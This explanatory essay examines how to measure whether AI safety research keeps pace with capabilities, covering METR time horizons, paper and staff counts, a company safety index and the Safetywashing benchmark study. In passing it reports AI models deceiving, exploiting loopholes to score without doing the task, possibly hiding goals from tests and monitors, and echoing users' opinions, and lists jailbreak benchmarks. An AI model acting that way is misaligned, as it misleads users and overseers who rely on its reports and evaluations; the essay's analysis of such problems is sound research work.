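# Measuring whether AI safety research is keeping pace with AI capabilities

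## What "keeping pace" means and why it is hard to measure

AI safety research is work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to find out how likely they are to cause it. It happens alongside work to make the same systems more capable, often at the same companies. Because capabilities have grown quickly, researchers, executives and officials often ask whether safety research is keeping pace, and they give opposite answers. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because the question has several meanings and there is no common scale for comparing safety with capability.

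*Capability* is what an AI system can do when it tries, whatever anyone uses it for. An AI assistant that handles a household's email and pays its bills can read an invoice, log in to the bank and send the money, and a thief could use the same skill. A *safety property* is a feature of a system that makes harm less likely or less severe. One example would be the assistant's ability to ignore a hidden line in a scam email telling it to forward the household's savings to a stranger's account. *Safety research* is work that aims to improve safety properties or to find out whether a system has them. An engineer who writes five hundred fake scam emails, counts how many succeed and retrains the assistant on the failures is doing safety research.

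Safety and capabilities overlap. A more capable assistant may spot more scams simply because it reads better, and a company could then present that capability gain as safety progress, which critics call safetywashing.

### Three questions in one

"Keeping pace" sometimes refers to effort, meaning that the money, staff and papers going into safety grow as fast as those going into capability. Anyone with good records can count these inputs, but a company could double its safety team without learning anything.

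Others judge by results, meaning whether the safety properties of models improve from one generation to the next. If last year's assistant obeyed 4 scam emails in 100 and this year's obeys 2, that property has improved, regardless of how many people worked on it.

A system can pass both of those tests and still be less safe to rely on than before. Suppose that in the same year the household's breadwinner lets the assistant run a small firm's payroll, so one successful scam can now take a hundred times as much money. The failure rate has halved, but the expected loss per scam email has risen fiftyfold. To keep pace in this sense, safety must improve as fast as the stakes require. The *adequacy gap* is the difference between the safety a system has and the safety its capability and uses require. In this example, the gap widened even though safety improved. It could also close without any safety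 research, if the firm took the payroll back.

So "safety research is growing", "models are getting safer" and "we are falling behind" can all be true at once. In public arguments, people often answer one of the three questions with evidence about another.

### A unit for capability

Measuring the adequacy gap would require comparable measures of capability and safety. There is at least one candidate for capability, the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

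METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *α* a number for how steeply success falls off, the curve is

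P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. If *α* = 1, the model would succeed on a fifth of tasks four times as long as *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, who would need longer than someone who already knew the code.

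METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. When METR introduced the measure, it found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little over threefold a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

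The speed of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Human times for long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable, so new tasks are needed.

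Results also depend on the kind of task. METR's November update included some work where success is a matter of judgment, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models are still improving at this work. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

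A deeper difficulty is that it is unclear how much capability a given increase in time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. In this fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step between them would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suspects that the exponential curve arises partly because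 people's completion times multiply as tasks get harder for them.

Still, Lewis grants that time horizon has a true zero and meaningful ratios, and that it is easy to understand. It is a usable unit as long as people don't equate it with capability.

### Why safety has no such unit

Safety has no comparable measure. Researchers report the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the share of its statements that are false, and the hours an expert needs to get past its defenses, among other things. These are in different units, and nobody can say how large a drop in false statements would make up for defenses that an expert can get past an hour sooner. An average of them all could also rise while one dangerous weakness got worse.

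Safety is also harder to measure by sampling. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and a few hundred tasks are enough to estimate it fairly well. Safety questions usually concern failures that are rare and serious. METR does not report even a 99% time horizon, because estimating it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could change the result substantially. The number of tests needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tries without a failure.

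Safety also depends on how a model is used, as the payroll example showed. A three-hour programming task is much the same wherever the model runs, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is excellent in a tool that suggests recipes and alarming in one that moves money.

### Barak's four fake graphs

Because there is no agreed scale, people who want to compare the two trends have to draw them by judgment. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, did so openly in March 2026. He uses "alignment" to mean roughly that a model follows the intent behind its instructions. The graphs in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) show his intuitions about four trends and plot no data.

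The first graph shows capabilities growing exponentially. The alignment graph has two rising lines, one for how aligned models are and a steeper one for how aligned they need to be. The distance between these lines is the adequacy gap. Barak thinks more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is "not sufficient to match the higher stakes". He lists as unsolved that models still give way to deliberate attack, deceive, and exploit loopholes to score highly without doing the task.

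Barak's third graph concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own long-term goals. He saw little of it as of March and called this perhaps the most important good news so far, because models that do not collude can monitor one another once people can no longer check everything. The last graph, on society's readiness for AI, is the bleakest, because he saw no sign that governments and institutions were getting ready.

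Readers of the post asked what the vertical axis of the alignment graph was supposed to measure. The horizontal axis showed capability on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies capability by the same factor. If the vertical axis is linear, a straight line for "what we need" means that each tenfold gain in capability requires the same fixed addition to alignment, say ten more points on some score. One reader doubted that fixed additions would remain enough as capability multiplied. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, the requirement is more believable, because each tenfold gain in capability requires cutting the failure rate by some constant factor, but a small distance on the graph can then represent a very large gap.

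Suppose each tenfold gain in capability leads to ten times as many consequential actions, so the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of ten, while safety research only halves the actual rate.

| Capability | Success rate needed | Success rate achieved | Shortfall in percentage points | Actual failures per tolerable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 99% | 98% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 10× | 99.9% | 99% | 0.90 | 10 |
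| 100× | 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.49 | 50 |

The two failure rates diverge on a logarithmic axis, even though the success rates converge on a linear one and make safety seem to be catching up. In general, if the failure rate must fall by a factor *C* for each tenfold gain in capability and research reduces it by a factor *c*, the ratio in the last column grows by a factor of *C/c* with each tenfold gain, which is five here.

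Barak replied that he had been vague on purpose, but that some version of a logarithmic axis made sense because when capability grows tenfold, one wants the probability of error to fall by some factor. He accepted that the gap could then do real damage, but thought it might be contained if people kept AI out of high-stakes settings or invested more in safety, as aviation did. The reader's objection seems right, and Barak's concession matters, because two lines can look nearly parallel on such a graph even when the shortfall multiplies at every step.

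Other readers objected to the lower line. They argued that people can plot only *observed* alignment, and because companies train against the misbehavior they observe, a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. Barak responded with more fake graphs. In one, models start hiding their own goals once they are capable enough, and in another they already do. He thought neither showed the actual situation, because tests and monitoring are imperfect but still useful, so the error in observed alignment is limited. His critics replied that nobody knows how to bound that error, a disagreement that changing the graph's axes can't settle.

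### The gap as an equation

The idea of a race between capability and safety is easy to write down. Let *C* be capability, *S* safety and *G* the gap between them, so that *G* = *C* − *S*. Then over time

dG/dt = dC/dt − dS/dt

and the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the same identity, with society's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt AI systems in the place of *S*. They also stress how little it says. It follows from the definition of *G* and is no evidence that capability is in fact outrunning anything.

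Subtracting a safety measure from a capability measure makes sense only if both use the same unit. Percentage points of refused requests, for example, cannot be subtracted from hours of time horizon. A common fix is to rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, but Sienicki and Sienicki reject this because putting two unrelated indices on the same range does not make them comparable.

METR's figures show why. The time horizon rose from 1 hour to 27. If an imaginary safety score rose from 60% to 90% over the same period, it gained 0.30. With 100 hours as full marks for capability, *C* rose from 0.01 to 0.27, a gain of 0.26, so the gap narrowed slightly. On a logarithmic scale, with 1 hour as 0 and 100 hours as 1, *C* rose from 0 to 0.72, so the gap widened a great deal. The models and test results are the same in both cases, and nothing in the data favors one scale over the other.

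The identity is informative only if *C* stands for the demand that a capability places on a particular safeguard, and *S* for how much of that demand the safeguard can meet. This is sometimes possible in a narrow setting. If AI agents at a software company propose 4,000 code changes a day and its engineers can properly review 500, both numbers count changes per day, and the gap is 3,500. If next month's figures are 8,000 and 600, the gap has grown to 7,400. But a gap in code review at one company cannot be added to a gap in resistance to scams, so Sienicki and Sienicki would keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure.

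Even an accurate measurement of whether the gap between safety research and capabilities is widening or narrowing would not show whether the gap is safe. It could widen for years and remain comfortably safe, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe.

People disagree about how much the rate of safety progress matters. Barak expects alignment to come from many rounds of experiment, each improving on the last, rather than from "one clever idea". On this view, partial progress accumulates, and faster safety progress is useful at any point. Some of his critics think that methods that work on current models will stop working once models can outwit the people who check them. If they are right, improvement before that point only delays failure, and a narrowing gap between safety and capabilities in today's models is weak evidence about whether the gap will stay narrow in later ones.

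## Counting papers, people and published safety tests

The simplest way to check whether safety research is keeping pace is to count it. Counts of papers, staff and money show how much effort goes into the research, and counts of published safety tests show how much companies disclose.

### Papers at three conferences

Machine-learning researchers present much of their best-known work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class was fairly narrow, covering misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models. The other three classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

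| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

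The 2026 count of 999 comes from two conferences rather than three. Safety's share is still comparable with earlier years because it is similar at all three conferences.

Safety papers were rare until 2023. Their share then nearly tripled in one year and roughly doubled again by 2026. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), which means training models to behave as intended, and adversarial robustness (298), which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. Another 286 papers are on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

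Some well-known topics hardly appear. The conferences accepted 9 papers on AI control, meaning methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and 5 on "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw so they can study it. A lot of safety research comes out only as preprints, reports or blog posts, so these numbers may depend more on where researchers publish than on what they work on.

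Most of the growth has come from outside the established safety organizations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Mainstream researchers may have taken up safety problems, or some may now describe work they would have done anyway as safety research because the label has become attractive. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't distinguish between these explanations.

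### Why other counts disagree

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, found many more papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, with output growing by 312% over the period. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

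The 2% is ETO's average over six years, while the 8.3% in the table is the conferences' share in a single, more recent year, so the two figures don't conflict. From 2019 to 2023, nearly the same years ETO covers, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, which is about half of ETO's share.

The remaining difference comes from how each count defines safety research and which papers it covers. ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognize safety articles under a deliberately broad definition, and warns that the model produces some false positives. ETO's share is also higher because the research clusters in *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, which fall under other classes in the conference count.

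The corpus probably lowers the figure because it covers all of science, and much of its AI research is applied work of a kind that rarely appears at ICML. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone between 2019 and 2024, roughly a tenth of all AI research in English. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the corpus also excludes articles without an English title or abstract, and research that companies and armed forces don't publish.

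More recent ETO data cover 2019 to 2024. American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. If the medical articles are a tenth of AI research, there were about 2 million AI articles, and safety's share was a little under 3%. These figures are too rounded to show that the share has risen.

The country figures also show why small changes shouldn't be given much weight. In the earlier data, American organizations had 30% of the safety articles, or about 13,500. The newer number is lower, even though the period is later and the total is larger. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations in the meantime, which is a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in American safety research.

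In another count, the share does not grow. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts papers at six conferences that match keywords related to "responsible AI", a term that covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. There were 329 such papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, or 4.6 times as many. But ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so research on responsible AI has grown about as fast as the conferences. The report puts its share at each of these three conferences near 8% and describes it as flat since 2019.

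Both results can be true. Research on the harms of AI in general has not grown as a share of papers at these conferences, while research on misalignment and the most advanced models has grown a great deal. A claim that safety's share of AI research is "rising fast" or "stuck" may only reflect how the speaker defines safety.

### People

Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so estimates of their number are rougher. One estimate for 2022 was about 400 full-time workers, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The same researcher's September 2025 update raised the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. He listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations, looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

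Some of this increase may come from a longer list. Growth from 300 technical workers to 600 in three years is 26% a year, but the curve that best fits the 2025 list rises by 21% a year. Individual entries can also be quite inaccurate. The list counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a staff member there estimated about 18. It counts 25 at a Cambridge research center, where an employee thought that only about a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

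A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only people at organizations known for safety work. It leaves out academics who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety, and one reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Its numbers for the large companies also look low, with 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

The companies could easily report the size of their safety teams, but most have chosen not to. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked nine AI companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that handles immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed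 eight subteams and projects, which makes the estimate of 15 people hard to believe, but it gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes.

### Money and computing power

There seems to be no public figure for the share of budget or computing power that any leading AI company gives to safety research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, which spent an estimated $9.7 billion in 2025, the available data are too limited to separate out even staff spending, let alone safety spending.

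In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited a public pledge by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, of an initial $25 billion for curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research, and OpenAI did not say how the foundation would divide the money. Even a precise figure would not show what share of OpenAI's own computers its safety teams can use.

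Outsiders have tried to infer the companies' priorities from what they publish. In one attempt, a language model judged from titles alone whether each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was about safety. The companies' shares of safety work are not comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to feature on their websites, whereas DeepMind's list is closer to a full record of its research.

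Real accounts would also need a definition of safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also helps make a product that businesses will buy. If one company counted all such training and another counted only research with no immediate commercial use, they could report very different safety shares of spending for the same activities.

### From effort to progress

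If the conference counts are accurate, safety research was catching up as a share of all papers but falling further behind in absolute numbers. The number of other papers for each safety paper fell from 299 in 2019 to 15 in 2025, while the gap between the two groups grew from 2,683 papers to 10,761. Over those six years, the conferences added twelve papers on other topics for every safety paper they added.

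Which of these numbers matters depends on what safety research has to do. If each new capability brings new safety problems, the ratio is the better guide because it measures safety work relative to other work. If there is a fixed set of problems to solve before AI becomes very powerful, the total of useful results so far matters, and capability research matters because it leaves less time to solve them. The difference between the two counts is of little use in either case.

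The ratio largely leaves out the most important capability research. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and they increasingly withhold the training code and dataset sizes for the most capable ones. Much of what makes new models better therefore never becomes a conference paper. Many of the "other" papers are about fairness or reliability and have little to do with making models more capable.

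Publication is also slow, as authors typically submit to these conferences six or seven months before they take place. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best public models roughly quadruples in seven months. A count of papers can therefore include safety methods that were already out of date when their authors presented them.

A count also doesn't measure whether a paper reduced any risk. A paper on a defense that every major company adopts counts the same as a paper on one that nobody uses. Some papers add to the count by showing that models are less safe than people thought, for example when a red team finds a new way past a safeguard. That work is valuable, but safety may well have looked worse in a year with many such papers.

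Citations give some indication of whether research is used. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so other researchers use this work. But a method can be cited hundreds of times without any company building it into a model.

Growth in effort still matters, because safety research was unlikely to solve much with 9 conference papers a year and has a better chance with 999. The counts are good evidence that it is no longer a tiny specialty, but weak evidence of how much safer it has made AI systems.

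### Which tests companies publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains spotty".

A missing safety score is hard to interpret. The company may never have run the test, or it may have run it and disliked the result. It may also have used a better test of its own, which nobody else can run. Companies choose which scores to publish, and independent testers do not always get the same results.

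Stanford HAI cites the patchy reporting, along with a rise in recorded incidents, under the heading that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with AI capability". But a developer can publish little about a safe model or many bad scores for an unsafe one, so the patchy reporting shows only that outsiders lack the data to judge. If one company reports a safety benchmark for this year's model but not last year's, and its competitor reports a different benchmark, nobody can tell from those scores whether either has improved or which is ahead.

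### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to get around this by having experts grade the companies. The Summer 2026 edition of its index, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers up to June 3. Seven outside specialists in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve, and each could decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

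| Company | Score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | No |
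| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | F | No |

The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing. Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain. Since all six domains count equally, a high grade for openness can offset a low grade for preparing for the most serious risks.

The four companies that did not answer the survey also ranked lowest. Perhaps companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys about it. But not answering also lowers a grade directly, because answering is one of the indicators, and indirectly, because reviewers then have less evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that what companies report is true, and it cannot assess some important matters, such as how much companies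 spend protecting their models from theft.

Changes over time are hard to interpret as well. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C, and xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from a D to an F. But the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel. Some of the decline could come from these changes rather than from anything the companies did. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed, or whether the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is meaningful.

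The index does pick up some things that counts and benchmarks miss, such as changes to companies' safety pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from this finding.

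But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that a company's grade does not certify how safely its models perform in use, because the grade combines technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to sign that statement and still build careful safeguards.

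The current harms domain comes closest to measuring the models themselves, but one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Four of its nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. If scores on those benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable, a company could improve its safety grade without doing any safety research.

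## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

Researchers can check whether scores on a safety benchmark simply follow capability by ranking a few dozen models by general capability and by safety score, then comparing the two rankings. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for a wide range of safety benchmarks and found that about half largely track capability.

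Later work builds on this study, but the models it tested date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, and all of them are far behind current ones. The individual numbers therefore describe models from that period, though anyone can rerun the method on newer ones.

### Where the word came from

Companies greenwash when they present themselves or their products as better for the environment than they are. In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) proposed the title as a matching word for AI. One of his examples of greenwashing is hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably do a little good, and some hotels are sincere, but Scholl suspects that hotels would worry less about wasted water if it cost them less. He thought something similar was starting in AI. A new company planned to train models to operate all software that accepts commands from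 other programs, which sounds like plain capability work, and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

The word "safety-washing" may be older, since one reader of the post remembered hearing it among people working on AI ethics in 2018. In January 2023, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) brought the idea to the Effective Altruism Forum and listed tactics such as choosing a convenient definition of safety or counting other attractive qualities as safety. A reader there pointed out that outsiders can check for greenwashing by measuring a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people might use the word against anyone whose approach they disliked.

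That objection is a good reason to measure this. Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who later came up with the idea for the 2024 study, first suggested a questionnaire. Researchers who said their paper reduced the risk of catastrophe would have to explain how and give evidence that they were not just advancing capabilities. Another LessWrong user compared this to the safety forms that psychology students rush through before a deadline, and expected it to produce more safetywashing.

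*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also proposes something closer to a test, a graph with general capability on one axis and a safety metric on the other. A new method might raise a model's safety score without changing its capability, or it might raise both. If it raises both, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. The paper asks researchers to report both changes and to aim for *differential safety progress*, meaning more safety than a model would have gained by default.

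Their example was anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image models that classify ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A method that improves anomaly detection only by making the model more accurate therefore makes it no safer than ordinary development would have. The 2024 study applied the same reasoning to many benchmarks.

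### A score for general capability

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The models came from eight families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models, and had between half a billion and 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their developers had released all of them for download. The main analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o, mostly for technical reasons.

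To measure capability, the researchers collected each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. These cover subjects including common sense, logic, school and competition mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge. The scores form a table, or matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

Raw scores are hard to combine, because models may differ by 50 points on one benchmark and by 5 on another. The researchers therefore standardized each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On a benchmark with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a model with 75 points gets a standardized score of 1.5.

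They then reduced the 12 columns to a single number with a technique called principal component analysis. With only two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a point on a sheet of paper. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points form a long cloud running from bottom left to top right. The *first principal component* is the direction in which this cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its *capabilities score*. The same calculation works in 12 dimensions, although nobody can draw it. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's standardized scores, then

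capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights *w* are the same for every model. They are the values that spread the models' capabilities scores as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a model's capabilities score would be a multiple of its average.

A single number can summarize 12 benchmarks well only if they mostly rise and fall together, as these did. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would account for little more than a twelfth. The figure for chat models is about what we would expect from the average correlation between two benchmarks, which was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%. The remaining 30% consists of strengths and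 weaknesses that the capabilities score leaves out, such as being unusually good at mathematics for a model of that general level.

Among chat models, the scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model. Zero is the group's average, so the scores only compare these models with one another, and a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. The scores reflect more than size, since Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, almost the same as the older Llama-2 70B Chat at 1.21, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

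### Comparing the two rankings

The *capabilities correlation* of a safety benchmark is the Spearman rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on that benchmark. Spearman's measure, written *ρ*, uses only the order of the models. If *n* is the number of models and *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

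The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models are tested on two invented safety benchmarks, X and Y, and ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank on X | Safety rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
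| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On benchmark X, four models are one place away from their capability rank and the fifth matches it. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Someone who knew only how capable these models were could guess their safety ranking quite well. On benchmark Y, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26, so *ρ* = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. This safety ranking has little to do with capability and, if anything, more capable models tend to rank slightly lower.

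Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. The correlation depends only on how the models rank, so it can be 100% even if the best and worst models score one point apart. They therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability increases. A company would gain little by advertising a one-point rise, so safetywashing is easiest with a benchmark that has both a high correlation and a steep slope.

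They also calculated the correlation between safety scores and training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train each model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The researchers had compute figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

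The compute correlation is a useful check because it does not depend on which capability benchmarks the researchers chose. It also gave similar results for most of the benchmarks that track capability closely. Among base models, training compute and the capabilities score had a correlation of 96.5%, so the size of these models and the amount of text they were trained on were enough to rank their capabilities almost perfectly.

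Any cutoff for a high or low correlation is a judgment call, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the study cites a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure nearly the same thing. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that reaches similar values is about as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability benchmark is.

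### What the study found

Higher scores in the table below always mean safer. Where a benchmark normally reports something bad, such as the share of attacks that succeed, the researchers reversed the score. All the figures are for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
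| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
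| GCG | Resisting computer-generated strings that defeat refusals | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Resisting tricks written by another AI | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
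| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

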